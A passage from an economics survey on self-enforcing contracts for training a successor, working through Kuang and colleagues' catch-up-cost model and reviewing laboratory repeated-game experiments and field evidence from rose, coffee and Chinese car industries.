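The left side is the catch-up cost, which the firm would have to pay if the expert withheld the last lesson. The right side is what the first lesson costs the expert in his last period, which is also the firm's payment. The discount factor drops out because both amounts fall in that period.

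With w(s) = 0.6 − 0.5s² and C(s) = c(1 − s), the rule becomes c(1 − s_1) = 0.5s_1², so

s_1 = √(c² + 2c) − c.

The table compares four values of c. The firm's net gain is its extra earnings in period 1 minus its payment. If the parties could make a binding commitment, the expert would teach everything in period 0, and their joint gain would be 0.5.

| Cost c of qualifying an untrained novice | Knowledge after the first lesson | Payment | Firm's net gain | Share of the possible gain |
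|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.009 | 0.12 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 59% |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 93% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.50 | more than 99% |

In the top row, the threat of having to spend 0.009 supports a gain about 14 times as large. As with the penalty of 0.01 in a single deal, the ratio is high because the first bit of knowledge costs the expert almost nothing. The ratio falls to about 1.1 in the bottom row.

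If the expert's earnings are w(s) = 0.6 − 0.6s instead, each unit of knowledge he teaches lowers his earnings by 0.6 from the start, and a small catch-up cost achieves much less. At c = 0.01, the first lesson is only 0.016, and the firm's net gain is 0.007, less than the 0.01 it pays.

### Three ways in which the threat is cheap

The catch-up cost can be small for the firm compared with the training it supports, as in the top row of the table, but this depends on the numbers. When c is 10, a novice who still lacks 5 per cent of the knowledge would cost the firm 0.46, about as much as it gains from the training.

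Unlike a firm that starts a price war, the expert loses nothing by carrying out the threat, however large C is, because he only has to stop teaching.

If both sides keep to the contract, nobody carries out the threat, so the catch-up cost C never appears in the firm's accounts. An observer who saw only fully trained successors and no spending on remedial courses might wrongly conclude that it was irrelevant.

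### How retirement changes the contract

Kuang and colleagues proved that the best contract with retirement is unique and includes training before the last period, whatever the discount factor. For example, with w(s) = 0.6 − 0.6s and δ = 0.5, the long-lived expert taught nothing. But with retirement, K = 2 and c = 0.1, the rule gives 0.1(1 − s_1) = 0.6s_1, so the first lesson is about 0.14.

The result guarantees only a little training. With the same payoffs and δ = 0.5, the first lesson shrinks to 0.04 if experts serve for five periods and to 0.014 if they serve for ten. In the ten-period case, the expert passes on nearly two-thirds of the knowledge to the novice in the last period, too late to raise the firm's earnings during that tenure. Impatient parties do better with short tenures because the catch-up cost is then always soon to come.

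Retirement also guarantees that the novice learns everything in K periods, whereas a long-lived expert never finishes training him. The training is still gradual, and the novice must have something left to learn until the last period. If he knew everything earlier, the firm would have no reason to pay for the lesson that completed his training.

A further difference is that the firm is strictly better off when its own potential cost, C, is higher at every level of knowledge below 1, as Kuang and colleagues proved. The old contract still works, and the firm now strictly prefers to make some of its payments. The parties can use this slack for a larger early lesson. As the catch-up cost grows without limit, the first lesson comes close to covering everything.

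A cheap substitute for the expert can therefore harm the firm. Suppose it costs 1 to qualify an untrained novice, and a college then offers a course that does it for 0.1. With K = 2, the first lesson falls from 0.73 to 0.36 and the firm's net gain falls from 0.46 to 0.29, even though the firm never buys the course. In Baker, Gibbons and Murphy's model, a performance measure that the firm does not use harms it in the same way.

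A firm could exploit this only to a limited extent. In the model, the firm must qualify every successor, whatever the cost. A real firm could leave the post empty or put up with a mediocre expert, so its loss could never exceed what a qualified expert is worth to it. A firm that deliberately made its novices hard to train elsewhere would also be taking a risk.

Whether the firm's best contract is also efficient is harder to judge than in the baseline, where no other self-enforcing schedule trained the novice further by any date. With retirement, another schedule may train the novice further by some dates, which matters because every expert was once a novice. In the paper's divided-task example, a fully trained novice earns four times as much, after the cost of effort, as an untrained one. Workers might therefore prefer a schedule that taught them less at first but more later, although the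 firm would earn less from it.

### An expert with no reason either way

The threat to withhold the last lesson is credible in the sense that the expert is willing to carry it out, but he is equally willing to teach. He neither gains nor loses by teaching, because he has already received his last payment and is about to leave. The contract works only if he teaches when the firm has paid and refuses when it has not. Subgame perfection allows this behavior because either choice is a best reply.

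Kuang and colleagues allow for the effort of teaching only in the model without retirement, where the firm's next payment can cover it. A retiring expert receives no payment after his last lesson, so if that lesson takes even a little effort, he will take the final payment and not teach. The firm will have to pay the catch-up cost whether or not it pays him, so it will withhold the final payment. He then has no reason to give the second-last lesson, and the same reasoning rules out every earlier payment and lesson.

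An expert who enjoys teaching causes a different problem. He will give the last lesson even if the firm has cheated him, so the firm can safely keep its money. The table shows the three cases for K = 2 and c = 1.

| The last lesson is, for the expert | When he gives it | First lesson | Firm's net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly unpleasant | Never | None | −1 |
| Neither pleasant nor unpleasant | If the firm has paid | 0.73 | 0.46 |
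| Slightly pleasant | Always | Almost none | About 0 |

The contract works only in the middle row. In the top row, the firm pays the catch-up cost for every successor, so raising that cost from 1 to 10 would cost the firm 9 more per expert without bringing the firm closer to full efficiency.

Many contracts in this literature leave a party indifferent, and a small adjustment usually fixes this. If the firm is indifferent about paying, the parties can plan slightly smaller lessons. If the expert is indifferent about giving a lesson before the last one, the firm can promise to pay slightly more for it. No such adjustment works for the last lesson, because the firm pays before it and the expert leaves after it.

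A bonus for leaving behind a fully trained successor might make things worse. If a court enforced the bonus even when the firm had not made its other payments, the expert would always want to complete the training and could no longer threaten to withhold it. To preserve that threat, the bonus would also have to depend on the firm's earlier conduct, and the expert would have to trust the firm, or someone else holding the money, to pay it after he had left.

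Small private differences in preferences would also defeat the threat, just as they defeated Bhaskar's pension scheme. Suppose that half the experts find the last lesson slightly pleasant, half find it slightly unpleasant, and the firm cannot tell which is which. Those who find it pleasant then teach it and the others do not, whatever the firm has done, so the firm gains nothing by paying and does not pay.

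Bhaskar and colleagues' general result is that such differences stop people from responding to past events that no longer affect payoffs. They did not study the training of successors, but the result appears to apply, because only the firm is long-lived and each expert sees only recent events. By the last period, a missed payment no longer affects anything the expert could earn. By contrast, Pei's arrangement between juniors and seniors survives such differences, because everyone in it strictly prefers what they are doing, except when two juniors meet.

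Resentment could make the threat credible. An expert who would rather not do a favour for an employer that has cheated him strictly prefers to withhold the last lesson after a default. If he is also glad to help an employer that has treated him well, he strictly prefers to teach after being paid. Even weak feelings would be enough if they outweighed the effort of teaching. The model leaves them out because its players care only about their own payoffs.

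Kuang and colleagues illustrate the last lesson with independent watchmakers. From 2007, Philippe Dufour and the two founders of Greubel Forsey taught traditional handcraft to Michel Boulanger. Boulanger then made a watch by hand that sold at auction for almost $1.5 million, and the money went towards passing on the craft. The example supports the prediction that masters near retirement will teach a potential competitor without holding back. But these masters volunteered, and people who teach for love of the craft would find it hard to threaten to stop.

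### If the parties talk after a default

Even if the expert is indifferent between teaching and not teaching, as the model assumes, the firm and the expert might still undo the threat by renegotiating after a default. Kuang and colleagues do not consider this, but the case with K = 2 and c = 0.1 shows what could happen.

If the firm refuses to pay the 0.064 it owes for the first lesson and the expert then withholds the last lesson, the firm must spend 0.064 to qualify the novice, and the expert gains nothing. Both would be better off if the firm paid him 0.01 and he finished the training. But if the firm expects to settle for 0.01, it will never pay 0.064, so the expert will not give a first lesson of that size.

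The threat still works if the expert insists on the full 0.064, as in Levin's answer to renegotiation, because the firm then gains nothing by defaulting.

If the expert can obtain only half of what the last lesson is worth to the firm, the largest payment he can count on is half the catch-up cost. The first lesson shrinks from 0.36 to 0.27, and the firm's net gain falls from 0.29 to 0.23, so the firm's stronger bargaining position makes it worse off. If the expert has no bargaining power, there is no first lesson.

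Talks after a breach by the expert are more dangerous. An expert who taught nothing in period 0 has more left to teach in period 1. The last lesson would then save the firm 0.1, and he would get half of that, 0.05. He would earn 0.65 in his last period if he had shirked and 0.60 if he had taught, so he would shirk.

To prevent this, an expert who has shirked must give the last lesson without pay, while an expert the firm has cheated must be able to demand payment. Miller and Watson's theory of bargaining allows this difference. In theories that rule it out, the expert gains by holding back his knowledge, and the early training disappears.

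### Experts who leave early

The firm benefits from a high catch-up cost only because it never pays it. In practice, experts fall ill, die or take other jobs. Suppose 5 per cent of experts leave before teaching anything, and the firm then earns only what it would with an untrained novice. With K = 2, the firm's average net gain is 0.27 if c is 0.1, 0.39 if c is 1, and −0.03 if c is 10. A moderate catch-up cost is now best, because occasionally paying 10 cancels the firm's entire gain from the training.

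Later departures do less damage, since the novice has already learned most of what he needs. If 10 per cent of experts instead leave after receiving the last payment but before giving the last lesson, the lesson's expected value to the firm falls by 10 per cent. With c at 1, the first lesson falls only from 0.73 to 0.72, and the firm's average gain from 0.46 to 0.43.

The model also leaves out the risk that a novice will quit, because its novices make no decisions. If the novice leaves just before his promotion, the last lesson is worthless to the firm, so the expert cannot punish the firm by withholding it.

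The US Securities and Exchange Commission lost nearly 18 per cent of its staff in 2025, partly through deferred resignations and early retirement buyouts. According to a report described by WorldatWork, more than half of the remaining employees said that those who left had unique knowledge or specific expertise. At least one manager cut output goals by 20 per cent. These losses came from the agency's decision to shrink, not from a broken agreement about training, but they show that part of the catch-up cost can be a long period of lower output instead of a one-time expense.

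### If later experts could punish the firm

Kuang and colleagues limit the punishment for default to the tenure of the expert the firm cheated. They acknowledge that a harsher punishment is conceivable, in which the next expert also refuses to teach, but reject it because a novice sees the lessons he receives but not the payments. If the lessons stop, he cannot tell whether the firm failed to pay or the expert failed to teach, so he has no good reason to blame the firm.

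If every payment were on a permanent public record, the firm could lose much more by defaulting. Take K = 2 and c = 0.1 again, and suppose that after any default no later expert ever teaches. The expert could then teach everything in period 0, and the firm would owe him 0.5. By defaulting, the firm would save 0.5 but lose 0.6 in the second period of every later tenure: a net gain of 0.5 from training and 0.1 in catch-up costs. It would pay if

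0.5 ≤ 0.6δ²/(1 − δ²),

which requires a δ of about 0.67. With a δ of 0.71 or more, it would pay even if there were no catch-up cost. The catch-up cost matters so much in the model partly because the firm has no reputation to lose with later experts.

Such a record would also help with the problem of indifference. The firm would pay to keep the next expert's cooperation, so the contract would no longer rely on a retiring expert's last lesson. But the record would have to reach back indefinitely. If each expert could see only the recent past, Bhaskar and colleagues' result would apply to this punishment too.

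Word of mouth is a poor substitute for a record because experts can lie. In *The Use and Misuse of Coordinated Punishments*, Barron and Guo (2020) studied a principal dealing with a sequence of short-term agents who communicate with one another. An agent can shirk and then demand payment by threatening to report that the principal cheated. Barron and Guo found that such threats can destroy cooperation completely. Investigating the agents' effort can restore some cooperation, but investigating the principal's actions typically does not help.

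Training has a partial safeguard against this kind of extortion, because the novice, who becomes the next expert, knows whether the current expert taught him. An expert who has taught nothing can hardly persuade him that the firm owes money for the lessons. The safeguard is weaker with later experts, who did not see the training and would have to rely on the novice's word.

The firm and the current expert might also break the rules together, for instance by agreeing on a secret payment that suits them both but undermines the contract with later experts. Ali and Liu (2026) developed a general framework for deterring such joint departures through future rewards and punishments in *Coalitions in Repeated Games*, and applied it to whether workers should be able to see one another's wages.

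## Laboratory and field tests of self-enforcement

Experimenters can test parts of the theory separately because they can control things that are hard to observe in a real business, such as the discount factor, the gain from cheating and what newcomers know about the past. Field researchers study dealings that involve larger sums and last longer, but they usually have to infer how patient the parties are and what each would lose from a breach.

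### Patience and cooperation in the laboratory

Most of the evidence comes from experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers, in which 2,415 people made more than 157,000 choices under 32 combinations of payoffs and continuation probabilities. People played one game after another, usually with a new partner each time, so they could learn from experience. The table shows the share who cooperated in the first round of a game.

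| Type of game | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ is too low for cooperation to be an equilibrium | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| δ is high enough | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| Cooperating is the worse bet with an uncertain partner | 36% | 16% | 20% |
| Cooperating is the better bet | 54% | 56% | 63% |

The last two rows divide the same games by the stricter threshold, which allows for doubt about the partner.

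The critical discount factor predicts well where cooperation will fail. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette found that where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, it fell to low levels as players gained experience. But about half of the players also defected in games where cooperation could be an equilibrium.

Part of the difference comes from how much a player loses by cooperating when the partner defects. In two versions of the game with a δ of 0.875, each player earns 1 per round if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. In the first version, a lone defector earns 1.33 and a lone cooperator loses 0.33. In the second, a lone defector earns 1.5 and a lone cooperator loses 3.5. The critical δ is low in both, at 0.25 and 0.33. But by the seventh game, 86 per cent of players cooperated when the possible loss was small, and only about a third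 when it was large. Cooperating is worthwhile if the chance that the partner will follow the trigger strategy, instead of always defecting, is at least 5 per cent with the small loss and 35 per cent with the large one.

People also respond much more strongly to the continuation probability after some practice. In 1978, Roth and Murnighan had people play a single repeated game under each set of conditions. Raising the continuation probability from 0.105 to 0.895 increased first-round cooperation only from 19 to 36 per cent. Using the pooled data, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated that with the same payoffs, the same increase would raise cooperation from 49 to 62 per cent in a person's first game, but from 20 to 81 per cent in the fifteenth. The theory may therefore be less reliable for decisions that people make only once or twice in a career, such as whether to train a successor.

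A known last round reduces cooperation, roughly as the theory predicts. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó found that people cooperated more in games that ended at random than in games of a fixed length, even when the expected length was the same. Cooperation rarely unravels completely, though. Fahn and colleagues note that people often cooperate early in a fixed-length game, and cooperation typically collapses near the end.

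### The punishments people choose

The most common strategies in these experiments are constant defection, the trigger strategy, and tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the partner's last move. People therefore use punishments to sustain cooperation, but Dal Bó and Fréchette point out that these punishments are not always credible in the sense of subgame perfection.

Tit-for-tat can fail that test in the workshop example. If one workshop sends shoddy goods once, the two take turns cheating each other from then on. At a δ of 0.9, the workshop due to retaliate can expect a present value of 26 from retaliating, compared with 30 if it forgives and both return to sending sound goods. A purely self-interested workshop would forgive, so the threat to retaliate is not credible, yet many people play tit-for-tat.

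The experiments support the basic argument about future losses better than they support the exact requirement that every punishment be a best reply. That requirement still helps identify which agreements would survive among careful, self-interested parties.

### Experimental labour markets

*Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions* (Brown, Falk and Fehr, 2004) reports a 15-period market experiment in which firms and workers chose their own partners, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma experiment the researcher assigns them. The experiment compared three conditions. In the first, the experimenters enforced the effort specified in the contract. In the second, workers could choose any effort after accepting a wage, and firms could recognise workers they had hired before. The third was the same as the second except that identities changed every period, so a firm could not find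 a good worker again or avoid a bad one.

Comparing the second and third conditions tests whether the prospect of continuing a relationship can replace a court. When nobody enforced the contracts, firms and workers formed long-term relationships on their own. Firms made most offers privately instead of to the whole market, and they stopped hiring workers who had made little effort. Brown and colleagues found that the threat of not being rehired strongly affected performance. In the successful relationships, effort was high and firms paid generously.

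The two sides shared the gains from trade equally. This looks like fairness, but self-interest can also explain the firms' generosity. Workers received the whole wage before choosing how hard to work, so firms had to make the job worth keeping, as with an efficiency wage. The pooled incentive condition allows an equal split but does not predict one.

*Competition and Relational Contracts* (Brown, Falk and Fehr, 2005) reports a follow-up experiment in which workers were scarce. Anyone who shirked could move to another firm that knew nothing about it, so unemployment was no threat. Workers still made a high effort because firms rewarded those who had performed well with wages above the market rate, a premium they would lose if dismissed.

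The result counts against the idea that firms need unemployment to discipline workers. It fits MacLeod and Malcomson's broader argument that unemployment is only one way to give a party something to lose. They predicted that firms would use bonuses when workers are scarce. A higher wage for past performance is a similar reward, though the worker receives it later.

### Fairness and reciprocity

These markets had a known last period, so the simplest version of the theory predicts no voluntary effort. One explanation for the effort is that some people return good treatment even when they lose by it. Selfish people may then imitate them as long as a good reputation is valuable. Fahn and colleagues trace this argument to a 1982 paper by David Kreps and others, who proved that uncertainty about a partner's preferences can sustain cooperation until shortly before the end of a finite game.

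In the component example, a good component is worth 10 to the buyer and costs the supplier 4, and each has an outside option of 1. Suppose the buyer pays 6 in advance, and four out of five suppliers will always do good work for a fair price. In the last period, the buyer receives a component worth 8 on average, so it nets 2, which is more than its outside option, and is willing to trade. A selfish supplier will skimp in that period and keep the whole 6.

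In the second-to-last period, a selfish supplier would save 4 by skimping but would reveal that it is selfish and lose the last contract. That contract is worth 5 more to it than its outside option, so it does good work if δ is at least 0.8. The same δ is enough no matter how many periods remain.

Under this account, an observer would see good work, dismissal for poor work and a decline in the quality of work at the end. If everybody were selfish and there were no known last period, an observer of a long relationship would see the same pattern without the decline. Researchers therefore have to study situations in which the future no longer matters to tell the two accounts apart.

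Dal Bó and Fréchette review several experiments, including one by Reuben and Suetens in which players could choose one action for the last round and another for any other round. Players cooperated more when the game might continue. They rarely cooperated when they knew it was the last round, even if they also knew their partner was cooperating.

In another experiment, Dreber and colleagues measured generosity by asking people to divide money with somebody who had no say in the split. More generous people cooperated more in the repeated game when cooperation could not be an equilibrium. When it could be, generosity made no difference, and most players said their main aim was to earn the most points in the long run.

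This is good evidence that self-interest explains most cooperation in repeated prisoner's dilemmas in the laboratory. It may not apply as well to workplaces, where people who have worked together for years can feel grateful to or resentful of each other. Macaulay's businessmen, for example, spoke of friendship and decency as well as repeat orders.

### Generations in the laboratory

Successive generations find it harder than fixed pairs to base their decisions on past behavior. Van der Heijden, Nelissen, Potters and Verbon (1998), in *Transfers and the Effect of Monitoring in an Overlapping-Generations Experiment*, had each generation decide how much to give to the one before it. People gave substantial amounts, but they did not give more when they could see what the previous generation had given. If fear of punishment had been their main motive, this information should have increased transfers.

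Offerman, Potters and Verbon (2001), in *Cooperation in an Overlapping Generations Experiment*, also asked people to write down complete strategies. Most chose safe strategies that ignored what earlier players had done, even when the experimenters recommended the trigger strategy.

These experiments and Xu and Potters's weak results for ongoing organisations give reason for caution about punishments that pass from one generation to the next. Kandori proved that such punishments can work, but not that people will find them. The results also give some support to Kuang and colleagues' decision to limit the punishment for default to the current expert's tenure.

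### Measuring temptation in the rose and coffee trades

Field researchers rarely know δ, but they can sometimes measure the temptation to renege. *The Value of Relationships* (Macchiavello and Morjaria, 2015) measures it for Kenyan rose exporters, who sell both to regular foreign buyers and at auctions in the Netherlands. Auction prices vary much more than the prices regular buyers pay.

Suppose an exporter has promised a regular buyer 10,000 roses at 20 cents each, and the auction price rises to 30 cents. The exporter could earn $1,000 more by sending the roses to auction. If it delivers them to the buyer anyway, keeping its promise must be worth at least $1,000 to it. Macchiavello and Morjaria used this reasoning to put a lower bound on the value of each relationship, and found that older relationships were worth more.

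Macchiavello and Morjaria also studied how reliably exporters delivered when violence after Kenya's 2007 election disrupted some of their production. Reliability first rose with the age of the relationship and then fell, whereas the oldest relationships should have been the most reliable if only the value of future trade mattered. Macchiavello and Morjaria explain that exporters in younger relationships were still trying to prove that they were dependable, while those in the oldest had less left to prove. The pooled condition leaves out this motive because it assumes that the parties already know each other's type.

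The lower bound does not show why an exporter keeps its promise. The $1,000 could represent lost trade with that buyer, damage to its reputation with other buyers, or the owner's dislike of breaking promises. In the notation of the pooled condition, the method measures the sum of F and the future surplus but cannot separate them.

Blouin and Macchiavello (2019) studied breaches of contract in *Strategic Default in the International Coffee Market*. Coffee mills often sell their output to foreign buyers before they deliver it. If the market price rises unexpectedly in the meantime, a mill with a fixed-price contract gains by defaulting and selling elsewhere, while a mill whose contract price follows the market does not. Blouin and Macchiavello found that unexpected price rises increased defaults on the fixed-price contracts but not on the others.

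"Strategic Default in the International Coffee Market" found that when coffee prices rose unexpectedly, mills defaulted more often on fixed-price contracts but not on contracts indexed to the market price. It estimated that roughly half of all defaults were strategic, meaning that the mill could have delivered but chose not to. This is some of the clearest field evidence that people break agreements when the temptation grows. Mills with either kind of contract sell the same product in the same market, so a general decline in honesty or a bad harvest would not easily explain the difference. The study provides less evidence on how much the defaulting mills lost afterwards.

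### Technology transfer in Chinese car ventures

Kuang and colleagues apply their model to the Chinese car industry. For decades, foreign carmakers that wanted to produce in China had to form joint ventures with Chinese companies, which could learn from them and later sell rival cars. The government corresponds to the principal in the model, the foreign company to the expert and the Chinese company to the novice. Kuang and colleagues find that the history fits their predictions of a large early transfer of knowledge, slow progress afterwards and more complete transfer when the parties are more patient.

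Bai, Barwick and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on whether knowledge reached the Chinese companies, in *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading*. Because all Chinese cars improved greatly over the period, they tested whether each Chinese company became good at the same things as its foreign partner, rather than just comparing its cars before and after. For example, BMW's joint venture with Brilliance made cars with strong engines. If Brilliance had learned from BMW, the engines in its own cars should have been better, relative to the rest of the car, than those of other Chinese companies.

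In a 2024 working paper, Bai and colleagues used surveys of car buyers from 2001 to 2014, which covered nearly all the important models and 19 aspects of quality. If a joint venture's model scored one standard deviation higher on some aspect, its Chinese partner's models of the same type scored about 0.1 standard deviations higher on it than other Chinese companies' models did. By this measure, the partnerships account for 8.3 per cent of the improvement in the Chinese partners' cars, or 31 of the 375 faults per 100 cars that the partners eliminated. The estimate leaves out any knowledge that reached the whole industry.

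The result is reasonably robust. Most of the larger joint ventures began when the Chinese partners made almost no passenger cars, so the foreign companies could hardly have chosen them for similar strengths. The researchers also reassigned the partnerships at random. An effect as large as the real one appeared in about 8 per cent of reassignments between whole companies and in 3 per cent of reassignments of individual models.

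This is evidence that knowledge moved, but it does not show that a relational contract was the reason. Workers who changed jobs account for about a third of the effect and shared suppliers for about a seventh, though Bai and colleagues caution that these shares do not establish cause. Unlike the expert in Kuang and colleagues' model, a carmaker cannot withhold what its former engineers already know. To the extent that knowledge spread this way, the government did not need to reward the carmaker for the transfer.

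The claim of a large early transfer does not fit the earliest joint ventures. Kuang and colleagues point out that foreign companies had to contribute know-how and product lines in return for their share of the venture, but Bai and colleagues describe technology transfer as "minimal" before a new national policy in 1994. The early ventures, including the one Volkswagen formed in 1984 with the Shanghai company now called SAIC, mostly assembled imported kits for outdated models. This let the foreign companies avoid import tariffs of around 200 per cent on finished cars.

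The prediction may better fit General Motors' venture with SAIC, formed in 1997 after the government had banned such kits and required research centres. Even there, a formal agreement specified what General Motors had to contribute, so the early transfer did not depend only on the promise of future rewards.

Slow progress fits the history well. SAIC did not launch its own passenger car brand, Roewe, until 2006, and Bai and colleagues found a clear effect only in joint ventures more than ten years old. But several other explanations also predict it. Companies need years to learn how to design a car, and the government began to promote Chinese brands explicitly only in 2004. The late effect is also weak evidence of the size of the first lesson, because most Chinese partners had no cars of their own in which early learning could have appeared.

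Kuang and colleagues also equate the government's continuing support for foreign carmakers with the payments in their model. One form of this support was a tax break. From 1991 to 2007, eligible foreign companies paid no income tax in their first two profitable years and half the normal rate in the next three. The timing of this tax break depended on when a company became profitable, whereas the model's payments depend on how much the company has just taught. Cheap land and guaranteed taxi sales could have been more flexible rewards, but a test would need to show that they followed transfers of technology.

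### General Motors and Volkswagen

Kuang and colleagues examine the prediction about patience by comparing SAIC's two foreign partners, General Motors and Volkswagen. In 2012 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that General Motors was withholding its more valuable technology, including some for cleaner cars. Volkswagen seemed more open, and worked with SAIC on electric and self-driving cars. Kuang and colleagues suggest that China's relations with the European Union were more stable than those with the United States. Volkswagen's venture would then have had a higher δ, which would explain why Volkswagen shared more technology.

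Both companies had the same Chinese partner, which helps the comparison, but two companies chosen after the fact are weak evidence about patience. Even if patience had no effect, one company would probably have been more open than the other, with an even chance that it was the one with the higher δ. Nobody measured δ separately, either. Political stability is a plausible proxy for it, but if Volkswagen had been the more secretive company, a different proxy might have seemed just as plausible.

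The two companies also differed in other ways that matter in the model. Volkswagen's venture was 13 years older, so it should have been further along in its training. General Motors may have expected to lose more from a competent rival. The evidence on Volkswagen comes from a company press release in November 2024, 12 years after the newspaper report on General Motors. By 2014, the quality gap between Chinese cars and joint-venture cars had narrowed greatly, and in 2022 China lifted its limit on foreign ownership. Volkswagen may have had less of a lead to protect by 2024.

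A stronger test would cover all the joint ventures and rank them by a measure of stability that the researchers chose before looking at the transfers. Better still, it would examine how transfers changed when a political dispute suddenly made a venture's future less certain. The model predicts that they would slow or stop, even if the technology and the partners stayed the same.

### How to test the catch-up cost

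None of these experiments and field studies measures a catch-up cost or adds a small penalty for default to a repeated relationship. They also do not test whether the best payment schedule is frontloaded or whether a principal stops paying when the next lesson is worth less than the payment.

A laboratory test of the catch-up cost would be fairly simple. Pairs of participants could play the firm and the expert in the earlier two-period example, with the firm paying a charge if the training is incomplete. Raising the cost of qualifying an untrained novice from 0.1 to 1 should increase the first lesson from 0.36 to 0.73.

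The same experiment could separate self-interest from reciprocity if the last lesson cost the expert very little. The first lesson should then disappear if experts are purely self-interested, but remain if they repay good and bad treatment in kind. Reuben and Suetens's players rarely returned a favour in the last round, but doing so cost them a significant amount. Many more people might reward or punish a firm if doing so cost them almost nothing.

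Researchers could look in the field for a change that made it cheaper to qualify a successor, such as a new college course near some firms but not others. If the model is right, early training and profits should fall at the nearby firms even if none of them uses the course. If firms were instead replacing their own training with a cheaper course, early training should fall only at the firms that used it, and their profits should rise.
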